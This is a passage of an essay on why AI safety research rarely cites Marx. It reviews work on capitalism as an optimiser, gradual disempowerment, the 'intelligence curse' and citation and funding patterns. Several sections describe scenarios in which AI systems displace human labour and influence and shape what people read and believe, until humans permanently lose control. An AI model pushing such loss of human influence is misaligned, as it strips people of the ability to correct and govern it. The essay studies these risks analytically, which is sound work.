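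Alexander did not mention Marx in his reply, and had no need to, since Chiang hadn't either. In 2014, though, Alexander had recognised the same insight in Singer's book about Marx. His reply offered a wider theory in which capitalism is one optimiser among several, and anyone who believes that theory may see Marx as having studied only one case. Alexander's readers took the argument further. One thought singling out corporations took a lot of motivated reasoning, and another said that every economic system has goals that diverge from what people want. Shalizi had said much the same about bureaucracies, but he was explicitly answering Marx.

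### Marxists on machines that can work

The most thorough Marxist book on the subject is *Inhuman Power* (2019), by the media scholars Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff. Its title comes from Marx's 1844 manuscripts, where he wrote that an inhuman power rules over everything, including the capitalist. The book argues that AI could become part of the infrastructure that all industries rely on, as railways and electricity did. It is sceptical of left-wing writers who expect automation to lead to communism.

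It also takes artificial general intelligence seriously, which creates a problem for Marx's theory of value. If only labour creates new value, Critch's production web stops being capital once it has no workers. Dyer-Witheford and his co-authors argue that a machine as adaptable as a person might create value too. If so, capitalism could continue without humans, and a Marxist could still call the production web capital.

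The argument seems to require machines that are free to change employers. Marx's worker owns his capacity to work and sells it by the day, but a company would own its machine outright, as it owns a loom or as a planter owned slaves.

Garrison Lovely, an American journalist, brought the debate to a wider left-wing audience with "Can Humanity Survive AI?", a Jacobin cover story in early 2024. He described a dispute among people who fear extinction, people concerned with present harms such as biased software, and people who want to build AI as fast as possible. He thought the first two groups had a common opponent in AI companies' pursuit of profit. Unlike Chiang, he treated the risk of extinction as a serious question and reported what safety researchers thought of it.

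Lovely then posted the story on LessWrong and on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good they can with their money and careers. His title mentioned both Jacobin and capitalism. A socialist argument could therefore appear openly on the field's main forums, though allowing a link is a smaller step than citing a socialist in a paper.

### Capital as a formal model

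Two researchers at ETH Zurich tried to make the comparison exact. Carissimo and Korecki (2024), in *Capital as Artificial Intelligence*, describe capital in the language of reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. In their model, an agent makes an observation *o*, takes an action *a* and receives a reward *r*, which is new capital. The capital accumulated by time *t* is the sum of all the rewards so far:

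G_t = r_0 + r_1 + … + r_t

Each unit of capital lets whoever controls it observe and act, and an action may produce new units. Suppose the smallest unit is £1 and earlier rewards add up to £100. A merchant uses the 100 units to buy and resell cotton, and receives a reward of 10. The merchant now has 110 units and can use all of them in the next round. This is Marx's M–C–M′ in another notation, and Carissimo and Korecki quote his statement that the circulation of capital has no limits. They also quote Nick Land several times.

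The notation makes it easier to see that the model leaves out where the extra £10 comes from, since the reward depends only on what the agent observes and does. Marx traced such gains to unpaid labour. The model also defines each reward as a whole number of units, zero or more. As written, it therefore cannot record a loss like that of the clothmaker who lost a penny on every roll, although Carissimo and Korecki do discuss economic crises.

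A group of units under common control has as much agency as it has units, so someone who owns nothing has no agency within capital. Marx's workers owned no capital either, but they could stop work.

Carissimo and Korecki link the origin of surplus value to the first farmers, around 10,000 BC, who grew more than they needed and could later store the surplus as money. Marx would have objected that surplus grain is not surplus value, just as he denied that the growing output of Indian peasants was capital. On this point their concept is closer to Alexander's Moloch, which is also much older than capitalism.

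They give the environment and war as evidence that capital has something like a will of its own. Most people want to protect nature and avoid wars, yet capital keeps growing through environmental damage and weapons sales. They admit that capital can also grow by improving nature, and that trade does better in peacetime. This weakens the case for a single will, because the same system seems to push toward opposite outcomes.

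### Growth as the wrong goal

In AI research, the alignment problem is how to make an AI system do what people intend and value. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that the economy has the same problem, and that it must be solved there first. They say an economy whose goal is endless growth already conflicts with human wellbeing and the environment, so they doubt it can produce AI that serves either.

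They draw on post-growth economics, which rejects rising GDP as a goal for rich countries, rather than on Marx. The difference affects what they propose. If growth is a goal that governments have chosen, governments can choose another. In Marx's account, firms have to grow to survive whatever governments aim for, so a change of policy would also have to restrain competition.

O'Neill and colleagues propose replacing optimising with satisficing, which means aiming for enough rather than as much as possible. AI safety researchers had already considered this for machines. Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* that an AI told to make a million paper clips might still use enormous resources to check that it had counted them correctly. Economies are less focused on a single goal than such an AI, and O'Neill and colleagues also propose caps on resources, which would limit the damage regardless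 of people's goals.

They argue less convincingly that developing advanced AI in a growth economy would mean training it to pursue growth. Companies train their systems to write code or answer questions, and a program can do both without pursuing economic growth. Their claim that competition, profit and speed push companies away from safety is easier to defend. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, who expects the rich to use AI to replace workers and get richer. "That's not AI's fault," he said, "that is the capitalist system." Hinton is also among the best-known people warning of human extinction from AI, so someone the AI safety field respects can clearly blame capitalism.

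O'Neill and colleagues make substantial use of the field's evidence. They cite a survey in which 38% of computer scientists put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more. They also cite Kwa and colleagues, who found that the length of the tasks AI models can complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that AI becomes more than three times as capable each year, but a model that can finish a task three times as long is not necessarily three times as capable.

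### If AI works as intended

Matthew Butterick quotes Marx in *Extinction-level capitalism* (2026), which argues that AI could end liberal democracy even if it never malfunctions and nobody misuses it. Butterick is an American writer, programmer and lawyer who represents plaintiffs in several lawsuits against AI companies, so he is not a neutral observer.

A tomato-picking machine changed who held power in California's tomato industry because it worked well. According to the political theorist Langdon Winner, only large growers could afford it. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and about 32,000 jobs disappeared.

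Butterick expects companies to replace most workers with AI, and the AI companies to become rich enough to give everyone else free or very cheap goods. He expects people who depend on those goods to side with the companies in any conflict with the government. A government has to respect free speech when it pays unemployment benefit, but a company can cut off a customer who criticises it. Earlier workers won reforms because employers needed their labour and politicians needed their votes. In Butterick's scenario, people would have only their votes, and might use them to protect the companies they depend on.

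Butterick cites Marx's remark in *Capital* that workers needed time to learn to distinguish machinery from "its employment by capital", and so to stop attacking the machines. He applies this distinction to AI, arguing that people worried about computer crime can treat it as a new technology with new dangers, but those worried about wages or democracy should treat it as the latest in a long series of machines that owners have used to concentrate wealth.

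Butterick also thinks AI will hurt many of the owners who adopt it. A law firm that replaces its lawyers with software saves money at first, but its competitors can buy the same software, and then none of them has anything special to sell. The employer in Marx's example who doubled his output lost his advantage in the same way, but employers as a class became richer. Butterick expects the companies that sell the software to keep the gain.

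Butterick's evidence for the political effects comes mainly from oil states, whose governments depend less on taxpayers because they have oil revenue. The Gulf monarchies provide generous benefits without democracy, but he admits that they were not democracies before they had oil. He relies more on Venezuela, which was a stable democracy from 1958 until the 1990s and then became authoritarian. However, Venezuela was also a major oil exporter while it was a democracy, so oil cannot be the whole explanation. Norway found oil in the 1960s and remains a robust democracy. Butterick replies that Norway has high dropout and unemployment rates, but these are not signs of a failing democracy.

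He ends the essay by saying that the AI companies still "need us more than we need them", which gives people the upper hand for now, but he warns that this may soon stop being true. Marx based his hopes for the working class on the same premise.

Butterick knows some of the literature on AI risk, and he explains Bostrom's paperclip maximiser and the computer scientist Stuart Russell's comparison of humanity's future with that of gorillas, whose fate now depends on humans. Chiang had mentioned proposals for "friendly" AI without saying whose they were, and Stross had discussed the paperclip maximiser without naming Bostrom. But Butterick mostly treats the field as a source of stories about runaway machines, and he names no paper on gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis closest to his own.

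He had little to lose by citing those papers, which came from his closest allies in the AI safety field and would have supported his case. Most likely he had not come across them or did not think they were relevant. Researchers in the field may have overlooked Marx for the same reasons.

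## Gradual disempowerment, and a count of whom the field cites (2025–2026)

"Gradual Disempowerment", a paper from January 2025, named the hypothesis closest to Butterick's. David Krueger, one of the paper's six authors, had also co-written ARCHES, which listed economic displacement among the conditions that make extinction more likely. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) later published a version of the paper in the proceedings of a leading machine learning conference, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

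Kulveit and colleagues ask whether humanity could lose control even if nobody misuses AI, no system seizes power and AI improves gradually.

### Why institutions serve people

"Gradual Disempowerment" begins with why large institutions serve people at all. People influence some institutions on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy. They also influence institutions without trying, because institutions need them to do the work. An officer planning a coup, for example, needs soldiers who will fire on a crowd, and some may refuse.

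To see how this second kind of influence works, suppose a government spends £10,000 on a child's schooling, and the child grows up to earn more and pay an extra £15,000 in tax. Even a minister who doesn't care about children has a reason to fund the schooling, because the treasury gains £5,000. If AI then takes over most of the work that schools prepare people for, and the extra tax falls to £2,000, the treasury loses £8,000 on the same schooling. Voters may still want it, but they can no longer persuade that minister by pointing to the treasury's gain.

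AI could weaken deliberate influence as well, since companies can ignore customers who have no wages, as Alexander had pointed out. Kulveit and colleagues add that institutions already reward some results that people dislike, and that AI may pursue those results harder than human employees do. For example, a company may profit from selling people things they later regret buying. Some of its salesmen will be too honest or too clumsy to exploit this fully, but software that learns from every sale might do so.

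The argument covers culture as well as the economy and the state. Until now, a song or a belief could spread only if people repeated it, and a belief that ruined everyone who held it tended to lose its believers. If AI systems write most of what people read and exchange ideas with one another, an idea can spread without doing its human readers any good. Critch's production web had no equivalent, since his automated companies won people over mainly with cheap goods.

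Each of these changes makes the others harder to reverse. Suppose voters want to tax automated companies and spend the money on jobs for people. The companies pay for campaigns against the tax, and many voters get their news and much of their companionship from AI systems that the same companies run. The legislature drops the tax and the companies grow, which makes the next attempt harder. People usually rely on the state to correct the economy, but here the economy has changed both the state and the voters. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in a permanent loss of human influence, which they count as an existential catastrophe even if no machine attacks anyone.

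Later papers place the start of the process differently. *Memetic Capture* (2026) calls culture "the entry point of the disempowerment spiral", because culture is where people form the values by which they govern everything else. It claims that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted election results, but its source for this is from 2014, too early to document most of the elections people argue about.

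*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how a democracy might fail to notice that people are losing influence. In its scenario, governments rush to help when an industry visibly collapses, but this slow loss never becomes urgent enough to deal with. Elections still take place, but representatives approve whatever AI systems recommend.

According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, people will probably compete with human-AI teams before they compete with AI alone. A journalist who lets an assistant choose his subjects and write his drafts may produce five articles while a colleague writes one. If the assistant's choices differ from what he would have chosen, the newspaper's values gradually change, although every article still has a person's name on it. Such teams make the early stages of disempowerment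 easier to study, but they also show why counting the people still in work could be falsely reassuring.

### The intelligence curse

Three months after Kulveit and colleagues' paper, Drago and Laine made a related argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), with clearer winners and losers. They expect companies to automate from the bottom up. In their example, an AI company in 2030 sells a system that does a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. Most firms first stop hiring graduates. In the next recession they dismiss their junior staff, and with each better system they remove another layer of managers, until a few firms have no human employees.

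Drago and Laine warn that a chief executive who keeps his staff because he likes them will be "crushed by competition" from companies that don't keep theirs. The Staffordshire potters had said much the same about their working hours.

Drago and Laine then say that governments and companies look after ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in taxes or profits, and they can threaten those in power by voting or revolting. AI that replaces labour removes the first reason. It may also weaken the second, because a government with automated police and soldiers has less to fear from a revolt.

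Like Butterick a year later, they take their evidence from countries that depend on oil or minerals. Such countries tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. The Democratic Republic of Congo has minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion, and about 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

The resource curse does not affect every country. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two countries that earned similar amounts per person from natural resources. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and in each, one autocrat then held power for decades. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog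 explain such differences by how rulers judge the threats to their power.

This comparison complicates the analogy more than Drago and Laine allow. Two rulers with about the same revenue, neither of whom needed taxpayers, treated their people very differently, so revenue alone does not decide the outcome. It also shows that the second reason, fear of the population, can do much to make rulers treat people well even when they don't need their taxes. Drago and Laine's pessimism therefore depends heavily on whether AI makes governments safe from revolt and from voters.

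Another study they cite is more encouraging for rich democracies. It found that most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway, the usual example, has saved more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine reply that few countries are as well governed as Norway was when it found oil. They also expect AI to be worse than oil, because oil runs out and needs people to manage it.

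Other authors have used the analogy less carefully. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes that governments tax AI use before they lose their reason to care about citizens. The tax would be charged by the token, the small unit of text that language models process. The paper's claim that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is very hard to reconcile with Oman's fall in child mortality.

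One reader of the essays doubted that an AI company could live like an oil state. Oil in the ground keeps most of its value whatever its owner does, but an AI system's owner has rivals who are always building a better or cheaper one. He has to spend everything on keeping up, and the result might be what Alexander had called an ascended economy. This is a good objection to the word "curse", which suggests a lazy ruler living on his income. It also brings the argument back to Marx, because an AI company that paid out its profits would soon be in the same position as the clothmaker who spent his.

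### Profit without workers

Kulveit and colleagues disagree most clearly with Marx about what happens to profit when nobody works. In Marx's theory, an economy that paid no wages would produce no surplus-value, and the same would be true of Critch's production web. In the gradual disempowerment scenario, the automated economy keeps growing, and that growth makes it dangerous.

A single profitable company without employees would not prove Marx wrong. He argued in the third volume of *Capital* that competition spreads the total surplus across all owners in proportion to what they have invested, so on his account such a company could profit from the surplus produced by workers elsewhere.

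| | Machinery and materials | Wages | Surplus from its own workers | Profit after competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated firm | £100 | £0 | £0 | £20 |
| Ordinary firm | £60 | £40 | £40 | £20 |

The two firms have invested £200 between them and the surplus is £40, so each earns 20%. The automated firm makes as much as its rival, but in Marx's theory its profit comes from the labour of the rival's workers. If the second firm also replaces its workers, the theory predicts that neither will make a profit, because there will be no surplus to share. Most economists would expect the owners of whatever remained scarce, such as land, energy or computer chips, to keep earning an income. Both views predict that the first company to automate will make a profit, and they disagree only about what happens once the last one has automated. We therefore can't use present-day company accounts to determine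 which view is right.

The gradual disempowerment argument is much closer to Marx on power. Marx's workers could win a ten-hour law partly because a factory without them produced nothing. Suppose a factory makes £10,000 worth of goods a day and its workers go on strike. If they do all the work, the owner loses £10,000 a day. If machines can carry on with 90% of it, he loses £1,000, and if machines can do everything, he may lose nothing. In this respect, gradual disempowerment is the limiting case of Marx's theory in which production no longer needs workers.

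Marx's predicted outcome differs from Kulveit and colleagues' because they disagree about profit. Marx argued that as owners need fewer workers, their profits also shrink, so automation undermines the owners too. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, only the workers lose power, and no economic force counteracts the loss. Someone who accepts Marx on power but not on profit would therefore expect a bleaker outcome than Marx did, in which people lose the means to resist and the system has no internal reason to fail.

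Marx considered something close to this. In notebooks of 1857–58, later published as the *Grundrisse*, he imagined machinery so productive that a worker would stand beside the process as its "watchman and regulator". He wrote that once direct labour was no longer the main source of wealth, labour time "must cease to be its measure", and production for exchange would break down. He expected this to give people free time to develop themselves. But he still had humans supervising the machines, and he did not ask what would happen to people if machines could do that too.

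Marx thought wages could not stay for long below what it costs to keep workers and their families alive, because employers would run out of workers. This constraint also disappears in the limiting case, where nobody needs to replace those workers. If software does an hour's work for 50p and a person needs £3 an hour for food and rent, no employer gains by paying the £3. Drago and Laine quote the researcher Matthew Barnett, who guesses a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence before 2045, and a two in three chance before 2125.

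Nearly everybody would then be too poor to buy much, but Drago and Laine argue that companies would sell to one another and to governments, which would still want energy, robots and territory. In the extreme case, they write, much of the economy "could run in loops that avoid human consumers entirely". Marx also wrote that capitalists force people to produce for production's sake, but in his account the economy still had to feed those people.

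Drago and Laine are closer than Kulveit and colleagues to Marx's view of who gains. They describe a conflict between people who own AI and people who live on wages, and their worst outcome short of extinction is a permanent aristocracy of people who were rich when AI arrived. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, humanity as a whole loses influence, including the owners. That resembles Alexander's Moloch, which leaves no lasting winners.

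Even so, Drago and Laine use "capital" to mean factories, data centres and software, and the money that can pay for them. This is nearly the opposite of Marx's usage, in which capital is a relation between owners and workers. Their definition lets them say that capital will replace labour, which would make little sense under Marx's.

Drago and Laine's remedies also start from Marx's premise but go in another direction. They want engineers to protect the world against disasters caused by AI, so that governments have less excuse to centralise control, and they want stronger democratic institutions. They also want tools that make people more productive instead of replacing them. Such tools would preserve the dependence on labour that gave workers their power, whereas Marx wanted workers to use that power to end the system. But as Drago and Laine's own chapter on automation explains, if a tool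 that replaces an employee is cheaper than one that helps him, competition will favour the replacement unless somebody subsidises the tool that helps or restrains the one that replaces.

### Where is the opposition?

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, has made the most sociological criticism of the hypothesis. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička 2026) examines Kulveit and colleagues' scenario together with one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. Jedlička welcomes their attention to politics and culture but thinks they use the social sciences "only superficially". Both scenarios describe people who slide towards catastrophe without serious resistance, and both rely on feedback that worsens the danger while neglecting feedback that might slow it.

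Jedlička mainly argues that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if its finances were sound. Similarly, workers who expect AI to take their jobs may strike or vote for a ban before it can. Jedlička calls a sudden social break of this kind a "social singularity" and thinks it could come before any machine is powerful enough to justify the fear.

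Marx's history of the Factory Acts supports Jedlička's objection. Anyone who had projected the trends of 1830 without allowing for strikes, petitions and quarrels between landowners and manufacturers would not have predicted the ten-hour day. But Kulveit and colleagues can accept that people will resist and still argue that resistance works only while institutions need the people who are resisting. The objection therefore weakens the claim that present trends will probably lead to disempowerment more than it weakens the account of what happens once people have lost their leverage.

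He also asks for a theory of conflict, citing *Class and Class Conflict in Industrial Society* (1959), by the German sociologist Ralf Dahrendorf, rather than Marx. Dahrendorf's book opens with a long account of Marx's theory of class and then revises it. Citing the later book is ordinary academic practice, but it means that a count of names will miss some of Marx's indirect influence.

### Counting the names

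With this caution, a count can still test whether the field ignores Marx in particular or social theorists in general. The count covers Marx, Ellul, Winner, Weber, Polanyi, Hayek and Olson. It also covers Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who study how political institutions make countries rich or poor and who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with Simon Johnson.

| Text | What the count covers | Marx | Others on the list | Other social thinkers cited |
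|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critch and Krueger, ARCHES (2020) | The whole reference list, over 250 works | No | None | Rousseau, Charles Perrow, Diane Vaughan, Irving Janis |
| Drago and Laine (2025) | Chapters 1 to 3 and most of chapter 4, of seven | No | Hayek, Acemoglu, Robinson | Adam Smith, Terry Lynn Karl, Eibl and Hertog |
| *Token Taxes* (2026) | The section on gradual disempowerment | No | Acemoglu | Anthony Giddens |
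| Jedlička (2026) | The introduction and the opening of the second part | No | Winner, Weber | Dahrendorf, C. Wright Mills, Robert Merton |

The count does not cover the body of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, the posts by Christiano and Critch, the full text of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* or the 2026 International AI Safety Report, so it is not evidence that Marx is missing from any of them. A single discussion of him in Kulveit and colleagues' paper would matter more than all four rows of the table.

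Within these limits, Marx, Ellul, Polanyi and Olson do not appear in any of the texts. Weber and Winner appear only in the article by Jedlička, who criticises the field from outside. By this count, no classical sociologist appears in the three texts by people who work on risks from AI or propose policies against them, which is consistent with disciplinary distance as an explanation.

The table does show some attention to society. Critch and Krueger cite Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, which argues that some technologies are so complicated and so tightly connected that serious accidents are bound to happen. They also cite Diane Vaughan's study of how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger, and a series of papers on how aircraft carriers and nuclear power plants avoid disasters. These works explain unintended harm, which is also the subject of structural AI risk. They are about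 organisations that run dangerous technology, so an engineer can use them without first taking a position on capitalism.

Drago and Laine draw on political economy instead, because they ask why rulers invest in their people. They cite several papers by Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, as well as papers on oil states, and link to Hayek's essay when they say that prices carry information. So both texts from 2025 and 2026 that use the oil analogy draw on some social science, which they take from modern research with data on many countries. A narrower version of the disciplinary distance explanation would fit better, in which authors read whatever social science answers a practical question and skip the older theorists regardless of their politics.

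The sample is too small to establish even this. If 30% of the field's long texts cited Marx, there would still be about a one in three chance that none of three randomly chosen texts cited him (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34). If half cited him, the chance would be one in eight. These three texts were not chosen at random, and the count covers only part of two of them, so it could easily have missed a citation. A proper test would search the full text of every paper on gradual disempowerment from a given year and compare the results with papers on the same subject by economists and sociologists.

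Marx's absence from one passage is more informative than the totals. Drago and Laine discuss intellectuals who gained influence by inventing whole ways of seeing the world, and worry that nobody will be able to do this once AI can produce ideologies in bulk. They name John Maynard Keynes, Milton Friedman, Hayek, Mill, John Rawls and Henry George, the American reformer who wanted to tax land. Marx would fit the passage better than George does, since few people who wrote about economics have changed the world as much.

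An author might not cite *Capital* because they haven't read it, but everyone knows that Marx founded an ideology, so his absence from this list is some evidence of political coding, or of a wish not to distract readers. The evidence is weak, because the six examples weren't presented as the best six, and Drago and Laine may have listed thinkers they liked. The omission also doesn't show that they avoid the subject of class, since in the same chapter they write openly about a "ruling caste" and a future underclass, and name violent revolution as one of four forces that have greatly reduced inequality in the past.

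These texts give theoretical difference less support than it deserves as an explanation for not citing Marx. The disagreement about profit would be a good reason not to treat him as an authority on an automated economy, but also a good reason to discuss him, since he is the best-known writer to have claimed that such an economy could not last as capitalism. Drago and Laine define labour and capital at the start of their third chapter but do not say how their terms differ from his, although a sentence on this would have fitted easily there.

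### What the authors acknowledged

Drago and Laine thank one group for reviewing the parts on economics and political economy, and another for conversations about political theory, the social contract and institutions. The first person they thank for reading early drafts is David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, and their introduction links to the gradual disempowerment paper. They also link to Critch's 2024 post on how an economy might stop serving human needs. The two accounts from early 2025 were therefore connected, so if Marx appeared in neither, that would be weaker evidence than his absence from two independent works.

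A LessWrong reader of *The Intelligence Curse* raised a different omission, complaining that the text seemed to avoid mentioning the risk of extinction. Someone who appears to be one of the authors replied that "the audience is primarily not LessWrong", that the case for their proposals held even if AI caused only lesser catastrophes, and that the series already covered too much. The complaint was a little unfair, since the third chapter does mention extinction as the worst case. Another commenter recommended more of the political science the authors were already using, on how a state's sources of revenue shape its institutions.

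Although the exchange did not concern Marx, it shows that the authors considered their readers when deciding how much to say about extinction, a subject far more central to the AI safety field than he is.

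## Politics, funders and audiences (2021–2026)

Researchers may avoid citing Marx because of what they think of him (political coding) or because of what they expect their funders and readers to think of him (audience management). Surveys offer some evidence about the politics of the communities many authors come from. The evidence about audiences is more scattered, and includes a dispute over one critical paper, the sources of the field's money, and campaigners' arguments about which allies they need.

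### The members' politics

The effective altruism movement has supplied much of the AI safety field's funding and many of its staff. Its members lean heavily to the left. In *EA Survey 2022*, which had 3,567 respondents, 76.6% were left-leaning and 2.9% right-leaning. The table shows the results of the next survey and the latest figures for LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's current blog.

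| Survey | Respondents | What it asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruists, 2024 | 2,078 | Position from left to right, with "libertarian" as a separate choice | 70% left or centre left, 11.9% centre, 7.3% libertarian, 4.5% right or centre right |
| LessWrong, 2024 | 279 | Which political label people "MOST identify" with | 36.4% liberal, 27.5% libertarian, 17.8% social democrat, 5% conservative, 2.7% socialist, 1.2% communist |
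| Astral Codex Ten, early 2025 | 5,975 | Political affiliation, which an analyst later sorted by American party | 65% Democratic, 10% Republican, 3% independent, 22% other |

The party figures come from *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey*, whose author did much of the analysis with AI-written code and told readers to be suspicious of it. "Other" includes libertarians, socialists and neoreactionaries. Alexander's own summary, *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025), is at least consistent with these figures, since only 7.4% of his readers had a favourable view of Donald Trump, although he had just won an election.

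None of these surveys sampled AI safety researchers. Only 41 of the 267 LessWrong readers who gave a profession worked in AI, and 35% of Alexander's readers were not very worried or not worried at all about existential risk from AI. The people who surveyed effective altruists also warned that nobody knows the movement's true make-up and that less committed members probably answer less often.

These figures rule out the simple explanation that the field ignores Marx because it is right-wing. But a liberal who wants higher taxes and better hospitals may still associate Marx with one-party states, and social democrats spent much of the twentieth century arguing with communists. Libertarians have more obvious reasons to avoid him. They are a large minority on LessWrong, and Alexander noticed in 2014 that many of the rationalists he knew were libertarians. A mostly left-of-centre membership is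 therefore only weak evidence against the idea that researchers avoid Marx because of his political associations.

The surveys also show that few members belong to the socialist left, where people are more likely to have read Marx. Of the 258 LessWrong readers who chose a political label, 12 called themselves socialists, communists or syndicalists (people who want trade unions to run the economy). If a paper's six authors were picked at random from those 258 readers, there would be about a 75% chance that none of them was one of the 12.

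Effective altruists have moved slightly towards the centre. Of the 228 people who called themselves "left" in 2022 and answered again in 2024, 61 had switched to "centre left".

LessWrong users disagree about whether the site has moved to the right. One commenter saw more links to right-wing writers and a new reluctance to discuss some subjects associated with the left. Others replied that the site had discussed Moldbug and other neoreactionaries years earlier, and that the share of liberals in its surveys had hardly changed. A general reluctance to discuss left-wing subjects would support political coding as an explanation for the lack of citations, but the commenter's examples did not include Marx. A survey of whether members have read Marx and what they think of him would be a better test.

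### The dispute over "Democratising Risk"

In December 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published "Democratising Risk", a critique of the study of human extinction. Both worked in the field, Cremer at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. They argued that a "techno-utopian approach" dominated it. Its followers hoped that technology would transform humanity, and gave great moral weight to the enormous number of people who might live in the far future. Cremer and Kemp thought that a small group with such unusual values should not decide for everyone which risks matter most. They wanted more varied methods and more democratic decisions.

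Cremer wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. She said some people had tried to stop them from publishing it, largely because they feared offending funders. Senior scholars had told them privately that criticizing the movement's central figures might make it impossible to get grants from sources such as Open Philanthropy, a large American funder. Cremer did not know whether these fears were justified. She also thanked the many readers who had disagreed respectfully and helped improve the paper.

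Some commenters on the forum welcomed the criticism and were troubled by the account of its reception. Others thought the paper misdescribed the field, or pointed out that a colleague may advise against publishing a paper simply because he thinks it is weak. In 2022, effective altruists held a contest with $100,000 in prizes for criticism of their movement, although judges can still prefer the kinds of criticism they find comfortable.

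Cremer is a reliable source on what her colleagues told her, but neither she nor they could know what a funder would have done. Her account supports the claim that some researchers thought about funders' reactions before publishing. Researchers would need to have such worries to avoid citing Marx for the sake of their audience, but the worries could have affected many other subjects without affecting whether they cited him.

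The pressure over Cremer and Kemp's paper is not evidence that researchers are pressured to avoid citing Marx. Cremer and Kemp told the field's leading thinkers that their whole approach was wrong. A funder would have much less reason to object to a paper on automation that credits *Capital* with an early version of its argument, since it doesn't attack anyone's colleagues. To show pressure against citing Marx, we would need something like a reviewer's note or an email advising an author to take him out.

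### Who pays for the research

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of very powerful AI, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Another important donor is Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype. US government agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment research, so many non-profits depend on a small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism.

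It is plausible that researchers funded by a Facebook fortune are reluctant to quote Marx, but this is an inference. Money from business has not always had that effect, since Marx wrote *Capital* with the help of money that Engels earned at a Manchester cotton firm.

Some evidence also counts against the inference. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, an online publication about AI. Transformer has described the field as an intellectual bubble and published attacks on billionaire investors. This donor therefore does not seem to punish every criticism of concentrated wealth, though Transformer's journalists may have more freedom than a researcher whose next grant depends on the same donor.

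Researchers who work for AI companies face more direct pressure. A former OpenAI employee, who asked for anonymity, told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications. He said this affected which projects people were willing to start, because they did not want to spend months on something the company would not let them publish. Such a process could discourage a paper that blamed competition between AI companies for the danger. However, Paul Christiano was working at OpenAI in 2019 when he wrote about companies that raise their profits by manipulating customers and regulators. According to the same article, companies such as OpenAI tightened their rules on publishing from around 2022, so his experience may not tell us much about researchers there today.

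The article is stronger evidence for disciplinary distance than for pressure from funders. AI safety researchers often share homes, offices and friends, and publish on LessWrong before or instead of submitting to a journal. In 2023, David Krueger, who co-wrote ARCHES and the gradual disempowerment paper, asked colleagues outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. One answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

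Natural language processing researchers have made a similar complaint about newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside. They say the newcomers ignore the main conferences and so keep rediscovering existing methods. People who overlook recent work in a neighboring field could also overlook Marx's Capital, published in German in 1867, without any political motive.

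### What writers say they leave out

AI safety writers have sometimes said openly that they choose arguments to suit their readers. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) explains why he became less keen to argue publicly from longtermism, the view that our effect on the far future matters enormously. He still thought the argument was valid, but talk of people who might live in a million years could confuse readers about how urgent the problem is. He thought it simpler to tell them that AI might kill them and their families within years.

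Häggström also writes that AI safety researchers used to treat proposals to slow down AI as more or less taboo because they feared looking like Luddites, the English workers who broke machines in the 1810s. He thinks this changed in about 2022. His account describes a whole field avoiding an idea associated with hostility to machines and industry in order to protect its reputation. But it is one member's memory of other people's motives, and many of them may have thought a slowdown was impossible or unwise.

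The Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group, hired John Sherman, a former television producer, as its director of public engagement. It parted with him a little over two weeks later, after listeners found podcast clips in which he said that the proper reaction to the AI race was to walk to the companies' laboratories and burn them down. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the organisation said such statements did not reflect its values, and Sherman said he regretted his words. The organisation was responding to talk of arson, so the case does not show how it would treat a critic of capitalism.

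These are documented choices about what to say, but none of them concerns Marx. The nearest thing to a comparison of one author's work for different readers set Allan Dafoe's academic article against his article for officials, and it was inconclusive. People in the field are therefore known to adjust what they say to their audience, but nobody has yet shown that this affects how often they cite Marx.

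Häggström's essay also suggests a reason for political coding that has little to do with the Soviet Union. He discusses Émile Torres, a philosopher who once supported longtermism and became one of its fiercest critics. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru group rationalism and effective altruism with several related movements and link them all to eugenics and racism. When an interviewer asked about the way forward, Torres saw little left to do except blame those responsible, and named capitalism and these movements.

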